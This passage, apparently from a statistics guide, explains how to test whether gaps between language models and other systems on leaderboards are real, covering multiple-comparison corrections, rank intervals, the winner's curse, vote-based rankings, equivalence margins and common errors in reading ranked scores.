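Many leaderboards publish only total scores, which do not reveal *b* and *c*. In July 2026, Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a paper on a software library for comparing models, tried to test such scores anyway. The data were the published accuracies of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, and ranged from 69.4% to 89.9%. For each model, Chandrahas made up a list of right and wrong answers that matched its accuracy, then compared all 36 pairs with an unpaired test and Holm's correction. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant:

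| Pair | Gap (points) | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 0.065 |
| Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.065 |

The three corrected p-values are identical because Holm's method never gives a pair a smaller corrected value than the pair before it in the list. Before correction, each pair has a p-value of about 2% to 3% in a two-proportion test. The 0.8-point gap is nearly as strong evidence of a difference as the 1.3-point gap because accuracies near 90% have less than half the variance of accuracies near 70%.

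Chandrahas points out that three is an upper limit. The invented lists don't show which questions each model got right, so the test has to treat two models' answers as unrelated. Real models tend to fail the same hard questions, which reduces the variance of the difference between their scores. By the formula for paired differences, a correlation of only 0.2 between the models' answers would make all three gaps significant after Holm's correction, and the lowest correlation Kotawala found between neighbours on MMLU-Pro was 0.45. With the real answers, all eight gaps would probably be significant for questions like these. The table Chandrahas used does not show whether all nine models took the test under the same conditions, and different prompts or scoring could also produce a one-point gap.

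## Testing whether the first-placed system is the best

A company choosing one summariser needs to know whether S1, the leader in the four-system example, is really the best, not whether S3 beats S4. The developer of S3 may care more about which ranks S3 could hold on other documents. Tukey's HSD only identifies the pairs that differ, so these two questions need other methods.

| Question | Method | Answer in the example |
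|---|---|---|
| Which pairs of systems differ? | Tukey's HSD | All except S1–S2 and S2–S3 |
| Which systems could be the best? | Multiple comparisons with the best | S1 and S2 |
| Which ranks could each system hold? | Rank intervals | S1: 1–2, S2: 1–3, S3: 2–3, S4: 4 |

Many leaderboards print a confidence interval beside each score, but those intervals do not show which system is best, because sorting by score favours systems whose scores were raised by chance. Suppose 20 systems are equally good and their errors are independent. Each system's 95% interval contains its true mean 95% of the time, but the leader is the system with the largest error in its favour, so its interval lies entirely above its true mean about 40% of the time (1 − 0.975^20).

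*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, found that the reported winner was truly the best model 0% to 58% of the time on data calibrated to the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. These figures do not measure how much harm a wrong choice does. If the true accuracies of the leading models differ by a tenth of a point, picking the second-best model does almost no harm.

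### Multiple comparisons with the best

The statistician Jason Hsu developed multiple comparisons with the best (MCB) for this question. The method returns a list of systems that contains the best one with 95% confidence. It takes each system in turn and checks whether another system beats it by more than chance would explain:

1. Subtract the highest mean among the other systems from the system's own mean. S1's gap is +2 points, because S2 is the best of the others, and S3's gap is −6.
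2. Calculate the threshold, which is the standard error of a difference between two means, √(2 × MSE / n), times the critical value of Dunnett's one-sided test. Dunnett's test compares several systems with a single control. With three comparisons and 12 error degrees of freedom the critical value is 2.29, so the threshold is 2.29 × 1.42 = 3.25 points.
3. Add the threshold to the gap to get the upper limit. If the result is zero or less, set the limit to zero and take the system off the list.
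4. Subtract the threshold from the gap to get the lower limit. If the result is zero or more, set the limit to zero and declare the system the best.

| System | Gap to the best of the others | 95% interval | Could be the best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | +2 | −1.25 to 5.25 | Yes |
| S2 | −2 | −5.25 to 1.25 | Yes |
| S3 | −6 | −9.25 to 0 | No |
| S4 | −13 | −16.25 to 0 | No |

S1 and S2 stay on the list, so the evaluator cannot declare S1 the best. The lower limit for S2 shows that it is at most 5.25 points worse than the best system, which a company might accept if S2 were much cheaper. Hsu showed in *Constrained Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multiple Comparisons with the Best* that the upper limits give the list of possible winners and the lower limits support choosing a single system, both at the same confidence level.

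The method examines four candidates but needs no correction for examining several, because the list is wrong only if it leaves out the best system, and Dunnett's critical value keeps the chance of that at 5%.

MCB's threshold is lower than Tukey's 4.22 points because each candidate faces three comparisons instead of six, and only a system that beats the candidate counts against it. However, Minitab's *What is Hsu's MCB?* notes that the MCB interval does not show the minimum amount by which a significantly worse system trails the best. In the example, MCB shows only that S3 is not the best, while Tukey's interval shows that S3 trails S1 by at least 1.8 points.

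Both methods leave S1 and S2 as candidates for the best system, but they would disagree about S3 if S1 had not taken part. S2 would then lead S3 by four points. That is less than the HSD of 4.69 for the remaining three systems, so Tukey's test would keep S3 in the top group. It is more than the MCB threshold of 3.65, so MCB would rule S3 out as the best.

SAS Institute's *Multiple Comparisons with the Best* (1996), the documentation for a program that runs the method, uses Hsu's data on seven brands of water filter, where a better filter captures more bacteria. Brand 5 averaged 206 colonies, brand 7 averaged 168 and brand 3 averaged 162. The method narrows the possible winners to brands 5 and 7. Tukey's test would also keep brand 3 in the top group, because it requires a gap of about 58 colonies to separate brands 5 and 3, and the actual gap is 44.

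MCB's advantage over Tukey's HSD grows with the number of systems. For the 42 runs of TREC-3, the MCB threshold is about 0.059 in average precision, compared with 0.082 for Tukey's HSD. Tukey's test would need about 96 queries instead of 50 to reach 0.059.

MCB makes the same assumptions about noise as ANOVA. *The Leaderboard Lottery* avoids them by resampling the prompts, keeping all the models' answers to each prompt together. Its lists of candidates for the best model contained the best model at least 95% of the time, but on the six tasks calibrated to the leaderboard they held between 8 and 35 models. Lists that long are too long for choosing a model, but they still rule out much of a long leaderboard.

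### The winner's curse

Even if the leader is the best system, its score is probably too high. If the four systems in the example were equally good, the top score would overstate its system's true mean by about one standard error on average, which is one point here. With 42 equally good systems, the average overstatement would be 2.2 standard errors. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The same selection effect makes scores at the bottom of a table too low.

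Real systems differ in quality, so the size of the overstatement depends on how many are close to the leader. Xu and colleagues estimate it from the same random samples of SWE-bench Verified tasks that they used to see how often each entry came first. They compare the winner's score in each sample with its score on all 500 tasks. The average excess, multiplied by √(268/500) to adjust for the smaller samples, is the correction for first place. They calculate a correction for every other rank in the same way.

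The two tied leaders on SWE-bench Verified fall from 79.2% to 78.3%, and the third entry falls from 78.8% to 78.2%. A gap of 0.4 points shrinks to 0.1. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven. Here are six of them:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 |
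| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 |
| Tau2, retail customer service | 114 | 7 | 84.21 | 82.01 |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 |
| WildBench v2, requests from real users | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 |

The retail and telecom benchmarks have the same number of tasks and models, but the correction is 2.2 points on retail and 0.2 on telecom. Five of the seven models on retail were too close to separate, so luck played a large part in which came first, while the leader on telecom was clearly ahead.

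Xu and colleagues tested the method by splitting each benchmark in half 200 times, ranking the models on one half and scoring them again on the other. The winner's score on the first half was too high by an average of 2.38 points, and the correction cut this to 0.73. In a simulation where they knew the true scores, the average overstatement fell from 1.41 points to 0.21. The correction removes only the systematic part of the error, so the typical error fell much less, from 1.97 to 1.55 points, and a corrected score is still uncertain.

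Xu and colleagues also compared the 0.9-point correction with the record scores of 2025. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times that year, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. They conclude that a developer needs a lead larger than the estimated inflation to claim a record confidently. This is a reasonable rule of thumb but not a test. The previous record was also the highest of many scores and so was inflated too, which means part of the inflation cancels when one record is subtracted from the other.

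### Choosing the best of many private variants

The correction covers only the entries on the leaderboard, not versions that a company tested and never published. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best. In the weeks before its Llama 4 release, Meta tested 27 private variants, plus another 16 on the site's leaderboard for images. The conference version adds that the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

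Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but their experiment supports their case. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. A company that published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

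Part of the gain from choosing among different variants is real, because some variants are better than others. Singh and colleagues gave the variants in their simulation different true abilities, so the rise in the top score reflects both luck and real differences in quality. They also report the size of the rise inconsistently, giving about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

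*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates, for neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, how many variants a company could have tested privately before its published lead stopped being statistically significant. With no hidden variants, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires a lead of 1.64 standard errors. If the company picked the best of 27 variants, Bonferroni's correction raises this to 2.90. That is stricter than necessary because variants of one model tend to get the same items right, so chance tends to raise their scores together. Yang and Chen estimate that 27 related variants give a company about as many chances of a lucky high score as 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

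The number depends on how closely the variants' scores agree, which outsiders cannot measure. Researchers who have all the data can still measure the wrong correlation. For five versions of a Qwen model, the correlation was 0.90 over all the questions pooled but only 0.46 for the average of two benchmarks, which is the kind of score the leaderboard ranks by. The smaller benchmark had 1,319 of the 15,361 questions but contributed about 91% of the noise in the average.

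Of the 394 neighbouring pairs on the first version of the leaderboard, 391 did not differ significantly, even without an allowance for hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. As on SWE-bench, neighbours on a long list are bound to be close, so we can infer little about wider gaps from this result. Among the other three pairs, the third-placed model's lead stops being significant if its developer tested three or more variants. The first-placed model's lead of 2.61 standard errors remains significant only if the hidden variants' scores had a correlation of at least 0.85. On the newer version of the leaderboard, one lead of 3.01 standard errors remained significant under every adjustment that Yang and Chen tried.

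### Rank intervals

A rank interval gives the best and worst rank that a system could plausibly hold. The best is one plus the number of systems that are significantly better, and the worst is the total number of systems minus the number that are significantly worse. In the example, no system is significantly better than S2 and only S4 is significantly worse, so S2's interval runs from 1 to 3. Because Tukey's HSD controls errors over all pairs, we can be 95% confident that all four intervals in the table at the start of this section are correct.

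*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) uses paired t-tests and applies Holm's correction to one system's comparisons at a time. This gives narrower intervals than correcting over all pairs, and each interval is 95% reliable for a system the reader chose before seeing the scores. That reliability is not guaranteed when the reader looks up whichever system came first, because that choice depends on the scores. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about the leader should correct over all pairs.

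The width of the intervals also depends on what counts as an item. Neuhof and Benjamini used the answers of 15 models to MMLU, with 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated each combination of question and wording as an item, the models were clearly separated. When they averaged within subjects and treated each subject as an item, the intervals overlapped, and three models could hold fourth place. When they treated each wording as an item, there was almost no overlap, even with only 57 wordings. The choice of subjects therefore contributes much more uncertainty than the choice of wording, and a narrow interval based on individual answers is weak evidence of how the models would rank on new subjects.

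With so much data, even trivial gaps become significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest fixing a margin in advance, such as two percentage points, and counting one model as better only if the test shows its lead exceeds the margin. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, they also predict a model's rank on a new benchmark. They calculate the model's rank interval on each existing benchmark, sort the lower and upper limits, and cut off a share of the most extreme ones. The prediction is valid only if the new benchmark resembles a random draw from the same population as the old ones.

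### Leaderboards that are still collecting results

The guarantee behind a rank interval assumes that the evaluator chose the number of items beforehand and calculated the interval once. Evaluators often look at results as they arrive and stop when the order seems clear, and each look is another chance to see a false difference. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models and checked the ranks 200 times during the evaluation. Ordinary rank intervals were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of the runs, depending on the test, instead of the intended 5%.

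In their alternative, an imaginary gambler for each ordered pair of models starts with one unit of money and bets a fixed fraction of their current money on the first model at every item. With a fraction of 0.25 and pass-or-fail scores, the money grows by a quarter each time only the first model passes and shrinks by a quarter each time only the second does. If the first model is not better, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, however often anyone checks.

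The method then goes through every ordering of the models, including ties. It discards an ordering when the gamblers who should not be winning under it average 20 units or more. A model's possible ranks are those it holds in the remaining orderings. In the simulation with six equal models, the method produced a false conclusion in 1.6% of the runs. Three models have 13 orderings but eight have 545,835, so larger leaderboards need a shortcut that may find fewer differences.

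On real results from 395 language models, the method identified the top three models on MMLU using only 6.2% of the full evaluation. It needed so little because most models were far from the top three, and it stops testing a model once it has determined whether that model belongs there. The twenty best models were harder to order. After half of the evaluation, the method had confirmed half of the differences between them on MMLU but none on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

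These results concern benchmark accuracy, because Khosravi and Huo treated the score on the complete benchmark as the true score. A second version of the method treats the items as a sample from a larger population, so it supports claims about new questions. Both versions allow the number of items to grow but require a fixed list of models, so neither covers a leaderboard that adds new models every month.

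### How often the leader stays first

The simplest check on a leaderboard is the bootstrap, which means repeatedly drawing a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, and ranking the systems again each time. In an early example, *MS MARCO*, Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021) resampled the queries of Microsoft's search benchmark of the same name 1,000 times. On the leaderboard for finding passages, the top run stayed first in 72.7% of the samples, and the second and third runs came first in 24.2% and 3.1%. On the leaderboard for whole documents, the top run stayed first in 91.2%.

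Craswell and colleagues concluded that the top-ranked run did not come first by luck. That is true of its lead over most of the field, since it never fell below third place. On the passage leaderboard, however, it stayed ahead of the runner-up in about three-quarters of the samples, which corresponds to a lead of roughly two-thirds of a standard error, far too small to be significant.

The bootstrap treats the observed gaps as the true ones, so the bootstrap percentage is not the probability that the leader is the best system. If two systems are equally good and one happens to lead by one standard error of the difference, the leader will stay ahead in about 84% of the bootstrap samples. In simulations from *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* where some models were truly tied, bootstrap rank intervals covered the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals based on pairwise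 tests.

The bootstrap is still useful as a warning, since a leader that often loses first place in the samples is not secure. For a 2026 contest on detecting false statements about images, Vázquez, Li and colleagues resampled the test data 25,000 times (*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*). The winner in English had an average rank of 2.9 and a 95% interval from first to tenth place. For SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues give the two tied leaders intervals from first to sixth place that contain only 80% of the samples.

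### Rankings based on votes

On Chatbot Arena there is no score table, because each vote compares only two models. The site fits the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a strength θ and sets the probability that model *i* beats model *j* at

1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

The fitted strengths are those that make the observed votes most likely, and their order is the ranking.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every combination is impossible, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two systems, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ranking model. Removing two of 57,477 votes put a different version of GPT-4 at the top of Chatbot Arena.

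| Leaderboard (human votes) | Votes | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

The two votes were losses by the second-placed model to models ranked 43rd and 45th. In the Bradley–Terry model, a loss to a much weaker opponent lowers a model's strength almost twice as much as a loss to an equal, so a few mistaken votes of this kind can matter a lot. Tamara Broderick, the senior researcher, said in MIT's *Study* (2026) that some voters may have clicked on the wrong answer or not paid attention.

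Huang and colleagues deliberately chose votes whose removal would change the leader, whereas removing two votes at random would almost never do so. Such a reversal is expected whenever the top two models are nearly tied, and it shows that the lead was tiny, not that the other ranks are unreliable. The researchers suggest that MT-bench held up better because experts judged the answers to its carefully written questions. But it also compares only six models, which makes a clear gap at the top more likely.

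Votes can support the same analyses as scores. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) calculates simultaneous confidence intervals for the differences in strength between all the models, then converts them to rank intervals by counting. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) builds a set of models that contains the true winner at a chosen confidence level. On Chatbot Arena data in which a version of ChatGPT-4o led, the set for Bradley–Terry strength contained only that model. Voters preferred it by a margin that chance could not explain, although people who do not use the site may have different preferences.

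## Common errors in interpreting ranked scores

### Reading "same group" as "equally good"

A shared letter does not establish that two systems perform equally well. S1 and S2 share the letter A, but the simultaneous interval for S1's lead runs from −2.2 to 6.2 points.

No test can show that a gap is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is smaller than a stated margin. The method comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual procedure, called two one-sided tests:

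1. Before seeing the scores, choose the margin, which is the largest gap that would make no practical difference. Suppose it is three points.
2. Test whether the true gap is above −3 points and, separately, whether it is below +3 points, each at the 5% level.
3. If both results are significant, call the systems equivalent within three points.

This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −3 and +3. For S1 and S2, treated as a single planned pair, the first test gives a p-value of 0.2% and the second 25%, so the evaluator cannot call them equivalent. Lakens distinguishes four outcomes of testing for both difference and equivalence, and the table shows an example of each, using the MSE of 5.04 and a margin of three points.

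| Case | 95% interval for the gap | 90% interval | Significantly different? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1–S2, five documents | −1.1 to 5.1 | −0.5 to 4.5 | No | Not shown |
| S3–S4, five documents | 3.9 to 10.1 | 4.5 to 9.5 | Yes | No |
| Two-point gap, 50 documents | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.3 to 2.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Half-point gap, 50 documents | −0.4 to 1.4 | −0.2 to 1.2 | No | Yes |

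An evaluator who picks the pair after seeing the scores should use the wider simultaneous interval instead.

The number of documents needed to show that S1 and S2 are equivalent within three points depends heavily on the true gap between them. If they were exactly equal, about ten documents would give an 80% chance of showing equivalence. If S1 were truly two points better, it would take about 60 for the same chance, because the true gap would be only one point below the margin.

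The equivalence margin also needs a justification. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses three points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that, and also reports results for margins of five and seven. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, uses ten percentage points. Twelve models were equivalent in the two languages within that margin, although a paired test found significant differences of up to 4.8 points for four of them. A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin, but ten points is generous, given that the first and thirtieth entries on SWE-bench Verified are only 8.8 points apart.

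Claims of equivalence rarely come with a margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a language model performs as well after compression, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. None came with a margin stated in advance or with the answers to the individual questions behind the claim.

Singh also calculates how many questions are needed to show that two systems are equivalent. Two compressed versions of one model disagreed on 17.7% of 1,000 mathematics questions, although their accuracies were only 0.58 points apart. At that rate of disagreement, Singh's formula gives 2,730 questions for showing equivalence within two points. That is too few, because the formula allows for the estimate straying too far in only one direction, so the chance of showing equivalence is about 60% rather than the intended 80%. Lakens's formula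 allows for both directions and gives about 3,780.

### Reading "significant" as "large"

Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, warn that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough. Suppose two systems disagree on 10% of the items in a pass-or-fail benchmark. The smallest significant lead then depends only on the number of items:

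| Items | Smallest significant lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 500 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 |

A lead of a tenth of a point would be statistically significant on a million items, but few customers would notice it. The effect size is the size of the difference, and adding items makes the estimate of it more precise without making it larger.

The opposite error is to treat a non-significant difference as small. S2's four-point lead over S3 is not significant under Tukey's test, but it is twice S1's lead over S2. *JudgeSense* (2026) studied how prompt wording affects language models that grade answers. In 13 of 24 comparisons on one task, the data could not have reliably detected an effect as small as the estimated one, so the paper did not treat those small estimates as evidence of small effects.

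Researchers often standardise the effect size by dividing the gap by a standard deviation, which gives Cohen's *d*. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The value depends heavily on which standard deviation is used. S1's 13-point lead over S4 gives 4.1 when divided by the standard deviation of the paired differences, but only 0.9 when divided by the typical standard deviation of one system's scores. Lakens notes that there are no agreed benchmarks for the paired version. When readers understand the scale, the plain gap in points is clearer.

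*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends giving the difference in natural units first, then its confidence interval, then the p-value. For S1 and S4, that means writing that S1 scored 13 points higher, with a simultaneous 95% interval from 8.8 to 17.2, before saying that the difference is significant.

### Treating groups as fixed properties of systems

S2 and S3 share the letter B when the evaluator compares all four systems, but that result depends on S1 and S4 being included. Removing S4 makes S2's four-point lead over S3 significant. Removing S1 instead raises the significance threshold from 4.22 to 4.69 points, because the remaining systems are noisier on average, so the lead stays nonsignificant. If the evaluator compares only S2 and S3, the threshold is 3.62 points and the lead is significant.

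The organisers of a competition and a participating team can reach different conclusions from the same scores because they compare different numbers of runs. Ferro and Sanderson say that organisers typically compare 50 to 150 runs, while a team compares around ten of its own. In an experiment on the 2004 robust track, they measured the proportion of differences found by uncorrected t-tests that were also significant under Tukey's test. With five topics, it was 26% when they compared all 110 runs and 63% when they compared each team's runs separately. With 125 topics, the proportions were 66% and 63%, so the choice of which runs to compare together mattered much less.

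Which systems to compare depends on the decision. A team choosing which of its five variants to release should compare those five, while organisers announcing a winner should include every entry. The published text should name the systems compared and limit its claims to them, as in "among the four systems compared, S2 and S3 did not differ significantly".

### Extending an overall lead to every part of a benchmark

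When an application made up of many small services fails, root-cause-analysis methods try to identify the service responsible. The RCAEval benchmark tests these methods on three applications. The method RCD had an overall accuracy three points higher than CausalRCA, entirely because it led by 21 points on one application. It trailed by 7.5 and 4.8 points on the other two. A company running an application like those two would choose the less accurate method if it went by the overall ranking.

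Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, looked for such reversals in three families of benchmarks. For every pair of methods, they compared the overall lead with its spread, which is the standard deviation of the lead across the parts of the benchmark. They then counted the pairs in which the overall leader trailed on at least one part:

| Pairs compared | Lead smaller than its spread | Lead larger than its spread |
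|---|---|---|
| Published methods, by application or scenario | 6 of 8 reversed | 1 of 15 reversed |
| The same, plus simple rules and baselines | 25 of 34 | 2 of 64 |
| Accuracy tables in the original benchmark papers, split mainly by type of fault | 27 of 31 | 2 of 39 |

This pattern largely follows from arithmetic. With three parts, a lead more than 1.15 times its spread cannot reverse on any of them, and with four parts the limit is 1.5 times. The rule summarises the tested parts well, but it did not predict the order of methods on a new one. When Hu and colleagues held out one part at a time and ranked the published methods on the rest, the ranking put neighbouring methods in the wrong order for the held-out part in 8 of 36 cases. This happened for 4 of the 19 leads that exceeded their spread on the remaining parts and 4 of the other 17.

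A reversal can also be noise. Two of the scenarios had only eight cases each, and only two of the 23 pairs of published methods had a reversal whose 95% interval excluded zero.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, applied three checks to the leading models on ten public leaderboards. A lead failed a check if Cohen's *d* across the tasks was at most 0.2, if the leader won on at most 60% of the tasks, or if removing at most 20% of the tasks could reverse the order. On MMLU, 39% of the pairs among the top 20 models failed at least one check, and on a time-series benchmark 75% did.

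The three checks overlap considerably. If the differences between two models across tasks follow a normal distribution, winning on 60% of the tasks corresponds to a *d* of about 0.25, and keeping the lead after removing the 20% of tasks that most favour the leader requires a *d* of about 0.35. Using all three checks is most useful when a few unusual tasks produce the lead. The removal check is also strict, since it drops only the leader's best tasks and any near-tie therefore fails it.

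Whether there is a clear winner can also vary between parts of a benchmark. Neuhof and Benjamini found that the 15 models they ranked on MMLU fell into several distinct groups on clinical knowledge but were almost indistinguishable on virology. An evaluator should therefore report the lead on each part beside the overall lead. For example, "RCD outperforms CausalRCA" could become "RCD leads by three points on average but trails on two of the three applications", which is only slightly longer.

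### Trusting small gaps when the reference answers are wrong

A significance test cannot detect errors in the scoring. If the reference answer to a question is wrong, a system that makes the same mistake gets a point and a system that answers correctly does not. Adding more questions of the same quality makes the ranking more stable but not more accurate.

BIRD is a benchmark in which systems translate questions into database queries. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked 200 of its reference queries by hand and found that 34% were wrong. They also built a program that compares each reference with queries written by four language models and learns which model to trust for which kind of query. After correcting for the program's mistakes, they estimated that 37% of the 1,534 references in the development set were wrong, with a 95% interval from 30% to 43%. Other audits they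 cite found error rates from about 7% to more than 50%, partly because they define errors differently.

Zhou and colleagues then asked how far correcting the references could move the gap between two systems. The estimate implies about 564 flawed queries. Correcting one can move the gap by at most two queries, which happens when the point passes from one system to the other. If every correction moved the gap by two queries in a random direction, the standard deviation of the change would be 2√564 / 1,534, or 3.1 percentage points. A one-sided 95% threshold is 1.645 times that, or 5.09 points. The top system led each of the next 20 by less than that.

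The threshold of 5.09 points is a worst case because good systems often give the same answer, and then a correction changes both scores equally. Zhou and colleagues call their figure an upper bound for this reason. If only a fifth of the corrections changed the gap, and by one query each, the threshold would be about 1.1 points.

Their comparison with BIRD's hidden test set also suggests that the figure is too high. Rankings on the development and test sets had a correlation of 0.66, while their model of the errors predicted 0.41. They suggest that both sets may contain similar errors, but the model could also have exaggerated the effect of the errors. The evidence is therefore a reason to distrust gaps of about a point at the top of BIRD, but it does not show that the leader is level with the 21st-place system.

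Allowing for random errors also does not protect against errors that favour one system. If a developer trained a system on data with the same mistakes as the references, correcting the references would consistently lower its score. The best remedy is to correct the references and rescore every system. If that is too expensive, the evaluator can check a random sample, publish the error rate, and see whether the leader still leads on the items that passed the check.

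### Ignoring run-to-run variation

Many papers report the share of tasks an agent solved when it attempted each task once. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two kinds of agent software. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation between runs exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely output at each step.

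With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the number of runs each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of *d* points on these tasks is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / d²

or about 9 runs for a gap of two points and 36 for a gap of one point. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gives the same two figures in its summary of a power analysis on this benchmark.

Repeated runs can change the order of neighbouring systems while leaving the rest of the ranking alone. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, ran eight agents three times on each task. These are the top four:

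| Agent | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Score in the main table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4-Preview | 34.6 | 32.7 | 40.2 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27.9 | 29.3 | 32.1 | 29.7 | 29.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 25.4 | 22.2 | 29.1 | 25.6 | 27.3 |

Hy4-Preview came first in all three runs, but the order of Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash is not reliable. Grok 4.6 scored higher in two of the three runs and on average, but the main table ranks GLM-5.3-Flash higher because it uses the median attempt on each task instead of the mean.

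A McNemar test or an ANOVA on single attempts counts the luck of each attempt as noise. It does not account for luck that affects all the items at once, such as the random choices made in training or compressing a model. Singh compressed models with two methods that each use a small sample of text to set their parameters, and repeated this with five different samples. In five of eight comparisons, changing the sample was enough to reverse the order of the two methods. To claim that one method is better than another, an evaluator has to repeat the training or compression as well as the test.

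Averages over runs can also hide how consistent an agent is. Suppose one agent always solves the same half of the tasks, and another has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Both average 50%, but over three attempts the first solves 50% of the tasks at least once and 50% every time, while the second solves, on average, 87.5% at least once and 12.5% every time. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting both figures alongside the average.

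People also attribute a score to the model alone, although one model's score on SWE-bench Verified varied by almost 30 points depending on the agent software. Naming the software is not enough to identify it, because results under the same name can differ. Liu and colleagues found three entries that used the same agent program with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on different dates and solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. An evaluator should therefore name the model, the software and the version of each.

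### Choosing the test or the metric after seeing the results

In the four-system example, S2's lead over S3 is significant under the more lenient tests but not under the stricter ones, so S2's developer could try them all and report one that finds a difference. The chance of a false difference would then be that of the most lenient test, the LSD. With four equally good systems and plenty of items, the LSD finds at least one false difference about 20% of the time.

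Choosing the metric afterwards can change the winner as well. Suppose the evaluator turns the example's scores into passes and failures and then picks the pass mark:

| Pass mark | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Three-way tie |
| 65 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | S2 |
| 72 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | S1 |

Less visible choices can have even larger effects. Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Hu and colleagues found that RCAEval supplied two versions of its input data for some applications. On one application, the method CIRCA led RCD by 31.5 points with one version and trailed by 9.6 with the other. Both differences were significant, so a researcher could have published either result in good faith.

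*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against choosing the best of several runs. The highest score tends to overstate a system's expected performance, an effect known as the winner's curse.

The remedy is to write down the systems, metric, scoring rules and test before scoring anything. Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored and every analysis they ran. If plans change, the report should give the results under both the original and revised plans, and explain the change. *JudgeSense* sets a reasonable example by disclosing that it chose its threshold for a meaningful effect after seeing the first grading model's results. Disclosure does not remove the risk of bias, but it lets readers allow for it.

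### What a published comparison should report

The table lists what readers need to check a ranking, filled in for the four-system example.

| What to report | Four-system example |
|---|---|
| Systems, with versions and any agent software, and when the evaluator fixed the list | S1 to S4, fixed before scoring |
| Number of items, how the evaluator chose them, and which belong together | Five separate documents, the same for every system |
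| Runs per item | One |
| Metric, treatment of failures, and any check of the reference answers | Score out of 100, no missing scores |
| Test, correction and significance level, and whether the evaluator chose them in advance | Two-way ANOVA and Tukey's HSD at 5%, chosen in advance |
| Mean scores, noise and threshold | 73, 71, 67 and 60; MSE 5.04; HSD 4.22 |
| Gap and interval behind each claim | S1 leads S2 by 2 points (−2.2 to 6.2) |
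| Margin for any claim of equivalence | 3 points, equivalence not shown |
| Lead on each part of the test set | S1 beats S2 on four documents and loses on one |
| Every system's score on every item | The table of twenty scores |

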